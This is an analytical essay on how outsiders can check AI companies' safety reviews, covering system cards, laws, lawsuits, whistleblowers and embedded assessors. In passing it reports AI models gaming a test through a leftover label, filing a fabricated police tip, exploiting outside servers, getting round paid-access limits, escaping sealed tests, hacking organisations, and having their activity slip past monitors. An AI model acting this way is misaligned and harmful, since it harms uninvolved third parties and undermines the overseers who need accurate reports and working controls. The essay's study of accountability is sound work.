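
Suppose Tarn announces that "our safety board reviewed Tarn 3 before launch." That could be true even if the board reviewed a version from a month earlier, never received the results of a failed hacking test, and asked for a delay it didn't get. The statement supports only the claim that a review took place before launch, but most readers will also assume that the board saw the final version, had all the test results, and agreed to the launch.

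### Three system cards

OpenAI named the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in its system card for GPT-6 Astra and linked the group's recommendation to the internal Safeguards Report. Google named the Responsibility and Safety Council in its April 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and said the council reviewed test data and made the release decisions.

Anthropic gave more detail in its February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One team tested the model and wrote a report, a second team criticised the report, and both documents went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic said the teams went through several rounds of feedback because the first results were hard to interpret.

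| Claim | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the review body? | Yes, the SAG | Yes, the two officers and the teams advising them | Yes, the council |
| A review took place | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| It came before release | Implied | Implied | Implied, though the card came about three weeks after the public could try the model |
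| It covered the released model | Partly; some outside tests used a pre-release version | Partly; tests covered several versions | Partly; the card covers a preview version |
| Reviewers had the evidence | Partly; the Safeguards Report informed the SAG | Supported for the two teams' reports | Supported in general terms |
| Advice was followed | Implied | The officers decided themselves | The council decided itself |

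The Anthropic and Google cards are more than a year and a half old, so the table is better for comparing how companies report than for ranking them today. Anthropic's September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 also has a separate section on the process.

At Google and Anthropic the named reviewers made the decision, so a card mainly has to identify them. At OpenAI the SAG only advises, so a reader needs to know both what it recommended and what the leadership did. OpenAI doesn't always say who reached a conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as writing that "we determined" both of its November models were Critical for cybersecurity. Under the Preparedness Framework, "we" should mean the SAG, but OpenAI doesn't name it in the quoted passage.

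Confirming that a card covers the right model is also harder than it looks, because companies reuse names. In August 2026 OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna while the July versions stayed in use in some products, so it had to distinguish them by month in the card. It ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, which is how most people use the models. That was sensible, but the results are weaker evidence of how the models behave at higher settings. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking didn't cover the Pro version of GPT-5.4.

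### What a company can leave out

Companies choose what to publish and have a reason to prefer good news, but the Astra card includes unflattering findings. OpenAI disclosed that in one biology test, some unfinished versions of the model had used a label the testers left in the software to work out how many correct answers to expect. It also included a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that up to 80% of Astra's reasoning summaries were missing in long cyberattack simulations, which could make the model harder to monitor. A company that only wanted to look good would probably have left out both. Still, readers can't tell from the problems a company admits how many others there were.

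Confidentiality justifies some of the gaps. The card's account of the safeguards summarizes the internal report and omits details that could help attackers. OpenAI also withheld the names of software in which Astra had found new flaws, since some of it might still be unpatched. But it wouldn't help an attacker to know when the SAG met, or whether it recommended the launch.

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), has relied on confidentiality more broadly. In 2025 he declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release, saying that its proceedings were confidential. Directors may well speak more freely in private, and naming a delayed model could reveal the company's product plans, but giving only the number of halted releases would not have inhibited directors or revealed those plans. Kolter later testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the SSC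 had formally asked for a delay twice, though both requests may have come after the interview.

His refusal wasn't a sign that the committee was weak, because one that had blocked five releases could have given the same answer as one that had never objected. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of OpenAI's sharper critics, told O'Brien that the new safety commitments could be "a really big deal" or just words on paper, and that nobody yet knew which.

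### When the news comes late

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported several unintended actions by its models. The best known involved Claude Haiku 4.5. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) dates it to 18 July. In an automated test, the model had to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police.

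Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out filling in forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the website didn't describe a suspect. The police said the tip was flagged as spam and nobody passed it on for investigation.

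They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) describes this as criticism of how long Anthropic took to report it. Taking two months to notice the tip would be a failure of monitoring, while noticing it within a week and then waiting would be a failure of disclosure. The public learned of the tip almost twelve weeks after the model sent it.

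Slow detection also affects internal reviews. Until somebody at Anthropic noticed the false tip, the company's reviewers couldn't take it into account when they judged other models or tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5 lists the model's safety when working autonomously among the things the company assessed, but it couldn't have covered the tip, which the model sent nine months later.

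Anthropic does deserve some credit for the October report. It also disclosed that Claude models had exploited software flaws on outside servers and got round restrictions to reach data available only for a fee. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

The company had also searched its past records for a related problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes four cases in which a model reached the open internet from a test that should have been sealed off, all in tests built by the same outside partner. Even a search that large depends on what the searchers are looking for. A polite message in a police form looks much less like an attack than the malicious software package that one of the models uploaded.

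Anthropic later judged that the models' actions in these tests were misaligned but narrow in scope, and published one of the transcripts for others to analyse. A transcript is better evidence than a summary because readers can check the company's interpretation against it. Anthropic also reported a result that weakened its best excuse, that the models had been told they were in a simulation. When its researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions.

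### What outsiders can find by comparing documents

Outsiders can sometimes check a company's account against someone else's dates. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release on 17 November 2026, the same day that OpenAI published OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the group gives this timeline:

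| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio got access to the model |
| 30 October | It sent OpenAI preliminary findings |
| 6 November | It received updated versions that were candidates for launch |
| 13 November | It delivered its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI released the model |

SecureBio found that an early variant, with some outer safeguards switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused such requests from the start.

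This is good evidence that outside testing took place before the release and that OpenAI acted on a finding. It also helps identify which model the testers saw, because SecureBio explains that the variants it tested shared the same underlying model but had different safeguards. It doesn't show that the SAG read either report. Four days is a short time to absorb a final report, although the reviewers could have had the preliminary findings for more than two weeks.

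Small differences in wording can also be informative. In September OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "our first model" to reach Critical in cybersecurity. In the November passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it said more narrowly that, among the models it was "deploying externally", GPT-6.2 Astra was the first to reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement. That claim would still be true if an earlier model had met the threshold and stayed inside the company. The qualifier may just be careful drafting, but outsiders can ask OpenAI whether there was such a model.

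Outsiders can also use old copies of a report to check a company's reasons for changing it. On 9 September OpenAI removed a chart from the Astra card's section on how often models reason about the way they will be graded. It recorded the removal in the change log and said it wanted to reduce confusion. Anyone who saved the original card can judge whether the chart was confusing or whether OpenAI might have removed it because it was unflattering.

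This method works best on companies that publish a lot, so OpenAI's detailed cards expose the company to criticism that a more secretive one avoids. The method also can't reveal a mistake that every document repeats.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026, the Midas Project used this kind of comparison in its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI had just released and the first it rated High for cybersecurity. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group concluded that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required special safeguards for a model with this rating, in case it was misaligned and, for example, deceived people, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities. OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place.

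The Midas Project and OpenAI disagree about when the framework requires those safeguards. The Midas Project reads it as requiring them whenever a model is rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the model's system card that they are needed only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company told Nolan that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the card was meant to clarify it.

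OpenAI's reading has some logic. A model that can't act for long without supervision has fewer chances to carry out a plan of its own, so safeguards against such plans matter less. But OpenAI published the clarification alongside the model it exempted, so outsiders couldn't know whether the company had always understood the rule that way. Calvin, who had read the relevant documents, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release, which seems right on either reading.

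The second disagreement is about the facts. OpenAI's spokesperson said that GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the SAG, had confirmed this. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That makes OpenAI's confidence harder to accept, though it doesn't prove the new model had enough autonomy to need the safeguards, since the framework sets no qualifying score.

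The complaint led OpenAI to say on the record that the SAG had taken part and what it had concluded on one point. That supports the claim that a review took place. A SAG document containing the narrower reading and dated before the launch would be much better evidence that OpenAI hadn't adopted that reading to fit the model.

The allegation mattered legally because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The state attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation, so its reply isn't evidence for either side.

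### Studies that grade companies from their documents

In a much larger comparison, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a score, quotations, their reasoning and suggested improvements for each company on each criterion, so readers can see where every score came from.

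Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so practices already in use could close much of the gap.

| Area | Median score | Best practice across all companies |
|---|---|---|
| Governance of risk | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risk | 16% | 47% |
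| Analysis and evaluation of risk | 17% | 39% |

The largest gap is in governance, which includes who decides and who checks the decision. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero, though Anthropic scored 75% and three companies, including Microsoft, scored 25%. Stelling and colleagues also found that it was often unclear who made the final decision or had a veto. They concluded that vague commitments make it hard to tell whether a company has kept them.

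Anthropic's 34% means that its framework contained roughly a third of the commitments on the list, by weight, not that the company does a third of what a careful company should do. A company that wrote excellent rules and ignored them would score higher than one that reviewed every model thoroughly but wrote little down. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that they graded whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and that scoring involves judgement. The criteria come from earlier work by some of the same researchers, so a company might reasonably dispute the weights.

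Anthropic replaced its policy two months after the study came out, so the company's score describes rules that no longer apply. Stelling and colleagues found that some earlier revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification. Grading each new version with the same criteria would help show whether companies continue to do this.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more than frameworks. A panel of outside experts assigns letter grades based on over 30 indicators in six areas, including current harms, governance and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. No company got above a D for preparing for existential risks.

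The index comes somewhat closer to measuring what companies actually do, because it includes results from safety tests that other people ran. But a lot of its evidence comes from public documents and a questionnaire that the companies fill in themselves. One company answered that outside testing came after wide internal use, an unflattering fact that the graders learned only because the company chose to disclose it. A company that skips a question may lose marks for secrecy while hiding something worse. The grades help show which companies make specific promises and answer questions, but neither study could have detected that a particular model was released before its review was complete.

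### Is a share prospectus better evidence?

Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 produced a different kind of company report. Under US securities law, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the offering documents contain a false statement about something important to investors, or are misleading because they leave out a fact. The buyers generally don't need to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors can be liable too, unless they can show they checked the statements with reasonable care. System cards don't carry quite the same legal risk, although investors in a listed company can sometimes sue over misleading statements outside the offering documents.

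A factual claim in a prospectus deserves more trust than the same claim in a blog post. If Anthropic stated in a prospectus that its two officers had approved every model before release, somebody would probably have checked the approvals first. A sentence such as "we are committed to rigorous safety review" would add almost nothing, because it is too vague for anyone to prove false.

The threat of a lawsuit also gives companies a reason to include warnings. A prospectus typically lists everything that might go wrong, and a warning that safety measures could fail protects the company whether its reviews are excellent or poor. Courts ask whether a fact would matter to a reasonable investor. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to elect directors almost certainly would, so the prospectus should be good evidence about that power. The date reviewers finished with one model might not matter to investors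 unless something had gone badly wrong.

A prospectus also describes the company at the time of the offering, so it can't confirm a review that happens the following spring. Only people who bought shares and lost money can sue over it. If Anthropic had left out something that mattered only to the Philadelphia police, the police could not have sued.

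## What can laws, courts and employees bring to light?

Laws in force by December 2026 can require an AI company to publish its rules for reviewing models and can penalize it for breaking them, but they don't require it to publish the reviews. Officials can demand more information than the public sees, and a lawsuit can bring out emails and sworn testimony, though usually years after the model's release. An employee could report a skipped review the same day, but only if they know it was skipped.

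### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. Its strictest requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

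Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The law's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects for the framework. They include how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it makes "the decision to deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally", and "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". The framework must also deal with internal use, including risks "resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms".

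In effect, the law requires a review process but not a review body. Tarn could comply by writing that its chief executive reads the test results and decides alone. The law also doesn't define "extensively", so it's unclear whether the 200 people using Tarn's unreviewed checkpoint would count as extensive use.

SB 53 makes it harder for a company to escape review by calling a model "not frontier". The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, including any later fine-tuning, so a company can't restart the count by retraining an old model. But outsiders rarely know how much computing power a company used, and a smaller model could fall below the threshold even if it is good at something dangerous.

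SB 53 also forbids a large developer from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about whether it has implemented and followed its framework. If Tarn announced that its board had reviewed a model before launch, but the board had met two days after launch, Tarn would probably have broken this rule. It would have a defence if the statement was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", for instance because the press office had relied on a wrong date in the company's files.

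Under SB 53, the public gets the framework and, by the day of release, a report that summarises the risk assessments and their results. California's Office of Emergency Services also gets summaries of the risks from internal use, which are exempt from the state's public records law. The company sends these every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Nobody automatically receives the reviewers' own report. A company that redacts a published document has to keep the full version for five years, but the law has no similar rule for the minutes of a review. The attorney general would have to ask for the minutes in an investigation.

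A company can still change its rules, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The law doesn't expressly require the company to publish new rules before relying on them, so it could apparently release a model under rules that no outsider had read.

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company with these duties. Only the attorney general can sue. No penalty had become public by early December 2026, although the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex gave the state an early chance to act. The group's founder told Nolan that the law requires very little, since a company can choose its own "voluntary safety plan" and then has to be honest about it.

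Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier proposals would have required outside audits, but the final law doesn't. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the law "foundational but limited" and asks whether a law built on disclosure can deal with catastrophic risk at all.

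Even a serious incident may not have to be reported. Companies must tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. But most of the definition requires an injury, a death, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or over $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach doesn't seem to have come close to that. The only other qualifying incident is one where a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Whether OpenAI's agents did that is debatable. Incident reports are also exempt from the public records law, so outsiders can't look up whether OpenAI filed one.

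*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that California unveiled further proposals in November 2026, including emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. With monitors inside a company, it would be much easier to establish whether a review took place than it is under the present law.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The amendments brought it close to SB 53, with the same revenue threshold and a similar duty to publish a framework.

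The amendments weakened parts of New York's RAISE Act. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that lawmakers cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a company $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. The original version also required a company to designate senior compliance personnel. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the company must now describe its "internal governance" instead. This makes it slightly harder to find out who was responsible for a review, because a company can describe its governance without naming anybody.

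New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours, according to Davis Polk. It also created an office that can write further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). That office may matter more than the penalties. If its powers are broad enough, it could tell companies which review records to keep.

### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

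European officials have more power than their American counterparts. The AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Article 55 requires companies to test these models, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, secure the models, and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require an internal safety review board.

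The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice is more specific. A company that signs it agrees to write a framework, to send the AI Office a report on each covered model, and to go ahead only after determining that the risks are acceptable. It must also assign responsibility within the company for managing those risks, overseeing that work, and checking it. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025, and Meta refused.

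The European Commission can request documents, run its own tests on a model, and restrict or recall it. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine companies that give it "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in reply to a request, so a company that submitted a backdated review record would risk a large fine. However, officials have to protect trade secrets, and the public may see only the outcome.

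The first real test seems close. The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October 2026, after agents from both companies had broken out of tests and hacked other organisations. Officials also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

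Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers models that escape from a test, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same question. The Act excludes research, testing and development on models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service", and the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face never reached customers. A recital to the Act suggests that a model used only for "purely internal processes" can also fall outside the rules.

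The Commission's best reply is probably that Article 55 requires companies to address systemic risks that may come from *developing* their models as well as from selling them. Bloomberg's sources similarly said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument works better for models already on sale in Europe than for one that OpenAI never planned to release. If it fails, the EU's strongest powers won't apply to the stage at which the worst known incident happened.

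| Question | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | EU, AI Act and safety code |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does it apply? | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Must a company have a review process? | Yes, but it designs its own | Yes, on California's model | It must assess and reduce risks; signatories of the code also accept rules on how they decide |
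| Must it follow the process? | Yes | Yes, on California's model | It must comply with the Act; following the code is one way to show this |
| Who may see the records? | The public sees summaries; the state gets confidential summaries on internal use | The public sees the framework; the state gets incident reports | The AI Office gets model reports and can request more |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
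| Known enforcement | No public penalty | Not yet in force | Requests for information, with investigations reportedly planned |

### Could an American official block a release?

Neither state law requires a company to get permission before releasing a model. Three federal proposals would change that to different degrees. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and that none would override stronger state laws. None of the three had become law by early December 2026.

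| Proposal | Who would examine a model before release? | Could an official block it? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan, revised in November) | Independent verification organisations | Yes, if it is dangerous, though the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff, announced on 3 December) | Independent verification organisations | Yes; a company would need approval for each advanced model |
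| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, a discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the company | Yes; the Commerce Secretary could stop a release |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one that would place government staff on site at AI developers, to test models before internal use as well as before release. That would have mattered in July 2026 if the rule covered experiments. But most of the act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model.

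A regulator can have the power to block a model without seeing what the company's own reviewers thought of it. It could test the model, find it safe enough, and approve it without learning that the Safety Advisory Group had asked for another month. To find out about overrides, a regulator would need the reviewers' recommendation as well as the test results. A short rule requiring companies to hand over that recommendation would help more with this than another round of tests.

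Officials may already have some of this power in practice. President Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI in June 2026. In July, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, described the resulting scheme as officially voluntary but noted doubts about whether it really was. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was calling it a "de facto" licensing system. The government hadn't published the framework, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect turn this approach into law.

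One decent argument against all of these proposals is that they favour the largest firms. Dealing with evaluators and lawyers costs a smaller company nearly as much, and OpenAI and Google already have staff who do mostly that. Large companies also wrote the frameworks that legislators now treat as normal. SB 53's preamble says that the major developers had already adopted them voluntarily. If the government licenses models, an established company can gain from each month a challenger waits for a licence.

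Supporters of the original FRONTIER Act, quoted by the Office of Rep. Obernolte, replied that the bill tied its duties to heavy spending on AI research, so smaller developers would escape most of them. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the rules on frameworks and annual audits in that version applied to companies with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. This threshold protects start-ups but does less for a company just over it, which would face many of the same costs as a rival twenty times its size.

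Large firms can also benefit from weak rules. In October *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the bill would serve the company's business interests and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. So a big company's support for a bill, or opposition to it, isn't a reliable guide to whether the bill is good.

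The other worry is that officials will misuse the power. They could delay a harmless model because they would be blamed for approving it but not for blocking it, or they could favour a company with friends in the White House. An unpublished framework makes this harder to detect. In Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy's answer is that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework", under clear rules and with outsiders checking. Political favouritism is a real danger, but it is a better reason to publish the criteria and allow appeals than to leave the decision with the company.

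### What a lawsuit can compel

A lawsuit can uncover records that no company would publish. Once a case survives early attempts to dismiss it, each side can demand documents from the other, question witnesses under oath, and subpoena people outside the case. In a dispute over a review, these powers could turn up the calendar entry for the meeting, the draft the reviewers sent, and the message in which an executive turned them down.

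Massachusetts' case against Meta shows how specific the evidence from a lawsuit can be. The state's complaint, which became public without most of its redactions in November 2023, quotes internal messages about Instagram filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. It alleges that several senior executives supported a ban on the filters and that Mark Zuckerberg personally rejected it in 2020. This was a product decision rather than a frontier model review, but a company is unlikely to disclose such an override in a transparency report. The alleged override took more than three years to become public, and the state chose which messages to quote.

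A lawsuit can bring a safety review to light only if someone has a legal claim and the review is relevant to it. A customer who used an unreviewed model but wasn't harmed has nothing to sue over. The testimony about the Deployment Safety Board came out because Elon Musk sued over OpenAI's founding mission, and the safety reviews were a side issue. Musk filed the federal case in August 2024, and the court heard Mira Murati's deposition 21 months later.

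Many cases never get that far, because companies settle. A settlement can be good for the person who was hurt, who usually wants compensation and an end to the case more than public access to the documents. But a court order often keeps documents exchanged before trial confidential, and the parties may have to return or destroy them when the case ends. The public sees only the complaint, a denial, and perhaps the settlement amount.

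Legal privilege keeps other records from outsiders. American law generally protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers if their purpose is legal advice. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, so Tarn couldn't hide the date of a review by mentioning it to its lawyer. But if the lawyer commissioned the risk report to advise on liability, Tarn could argue that the whole report was privileged. A company that expects lawsuits therefore has a reason to run its most awkward reviews through its lawyers.

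The GPT-4 Turbo dispute is about what OpenAI's legal department told Sam Altman, and a company can often keep that kind of conversation secret under attorney-client privilege. The privilege would belong to OpenAI, so Jason Kwon couldn't waive it on his own.

Shareholders can sometimes get a company's internal records more quickly, before filing a lawsuit. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, shareholders used Delaware law to do this, then sued the directors. The records helped persuade a judge in 2021 to let the case proceed, partly because the board had had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. The case settled for $237.5 million before trial.

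Anthropic is also a Delaware company, and since November 2026 anyone can buy its shares. But in 2025 Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records, largely to formal material such as minutes and papers that went to the directors. Shareholders probably couldn't obtain a reviewer's objection that went no further than the chief executive. This is another reason for reviewers to send their objections to the board.

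### What employees can report, and to whom

SB 53 most strongly protects "covered employees", the staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53's transparency rules.

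The law requires a large company to follow its own framework. An employee who sees it release a model without a review the framework requires can therefore report the violation, which is much easier than proving that the model is dangerous. Employees didn't have this option in 2022, when OpenAI and Microsoft had only a private agreement to send models to their joint board. Because many whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, the employee who told Tasha McCauley about the India test may have had little legal protection.

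An override is harder to report. If the framework lets the chief executive reject the reviewers' advice, doing so isn't a violation, and the employee must instead show a specific and substantial danger.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. The quarterly sharing excludes any officer or director accused in the report. On paper, this is better than Boeing's portal, where managers could end up investigating their own part of the company.

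An employee who alleges retaliation has to show that the protected report contributed to the dismissal or other punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. These rules could matter in cases like OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, quote one of them as believing they were "fired for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI". That belief doesn't prove the company's motive, and caring about safety isn't in itself a protected report. A court would want to know what the researchers had reported, to whom, and when.

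SB 53's new whistleblower protections don't cover talking to a journalist. They also exclude contractors and most engineers, although an older California law still protects ordinary employees who report violations to the authorities or their managers. Employees' reports are exempt from the public records law. From 2027 the attorney general will publish an annual summary of these reports with names and companies removed, so the public might learn that someone reported a skipped review but not which company skipped it.

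European law protects more people. The EU's whistleblower directive covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and since August 2026 it has applied to reports about breaches of the AI Act. People can report inside the company or go straight to the authorities, and the AI Office has its own confidential channel. They can go public if the authorities don't act in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. A confidentiality agreement can't remove these rights. The directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so it is less clear how much it helps an engineer in San Francisco whose employer sells its models in Europe.

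The United States has no federal equivalent for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with support from both parties in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report AI security flaws or violations, and would stop companies from making them sign those rights away. The bill doesn't appear to have passed as of early December 2026.

### Contracts, shares and missing knowledge

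SB 53 bars companies from using contracts to stop covered employees from making protected reports. This rule would have made part of OpenAI's old exit agreements unenforceable against safety staff who went to the attorney general. It doesn't stop a company from enforcing ordinary confidentiality against someone who gives the reviewers' report to a newspaper.

Owning shares can keep employees quiet even if nobody threatens them. Suppose a safety researcher at Tarn has $3 million in stock, half of which she will receive only if she stays two more years. If she reports a skipped review and the company loses a big customer, her shares lose value even if nobody retaliates. If she resigns in protest, she gives up the half she hasn't received. Daniel Kokotajlo was willing to risk his OpenAI shares, but designing a system that relies on people doing that would be unwise.

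A stock market listing, however, makes it a little easier for employees to speak up. Employees of listed companies have federal protection when they report what they reasonably believe is securities fraud, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can pay a share of large penalties to people who bring it useful information. An Anthropic employee who knew that the prospectus misdescribed a review could use this route, but it would not help if the company had skipped a review and never mentioned that review to investors.

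The larger problem is that most staff who don't attend a review can't know whether it took place. An engineer who sees a model go live on Monday without having heard about a meeting can't rule out that the reviewers approved it on Friday. SB 53 requires a company to tell covered employees about their right to report, but not to tell them when a review is due or finished. At OpenAI, a worried engineer could start by asking for the promised summary of the Safety Advisory Group's decisions. If the company refused, the engineer would at least have something definite to report.

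Only the reviewers, the staff who wrote the reports, and a few executives know what happened in a review. If one of them complains about a particular meeting through an anonymous channel, the company may soon identify them by working out who was there.

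## How could outsiders check that a review took place?

An outsider would have to start with the models a company is running and look for a review of each one. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a check of an AI developer. But it has become more feasible because Anthropic and OpenAI have begun letting outside assessors work inside their companies, close to the reviewers and their records.

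### The assessors now inside

AI companies have let outsiders test models before release for years, and OpenAI says it has done so since the launch of GPT-4. But testing a model over the internet only shows outsiders how it behaves, so they can't tell who approved it. An embedded assessor, an outside evaluator with continuing access inside a company under agreed terms, may also be able to question staff and read internal documents.

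The first attempts at outside checks were small. According to GovAI, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 attacking the systems that monitor its internal agents. Changing a single setting let some of the agents' activity bypass the monitors, a flaw that would have been hard to spot without knowledge of Anthropic's systems. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, but they couldn't query the model involved.

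In September Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access at Anthropic, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that the company had started giving a METR team this access. A month later, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them have explained their terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the other assessors' jobs.

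| Assessor and host | Team and length | What it examines | Main limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Risks from Anthropic's models, and how much AI speeds up its research | Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto a report |
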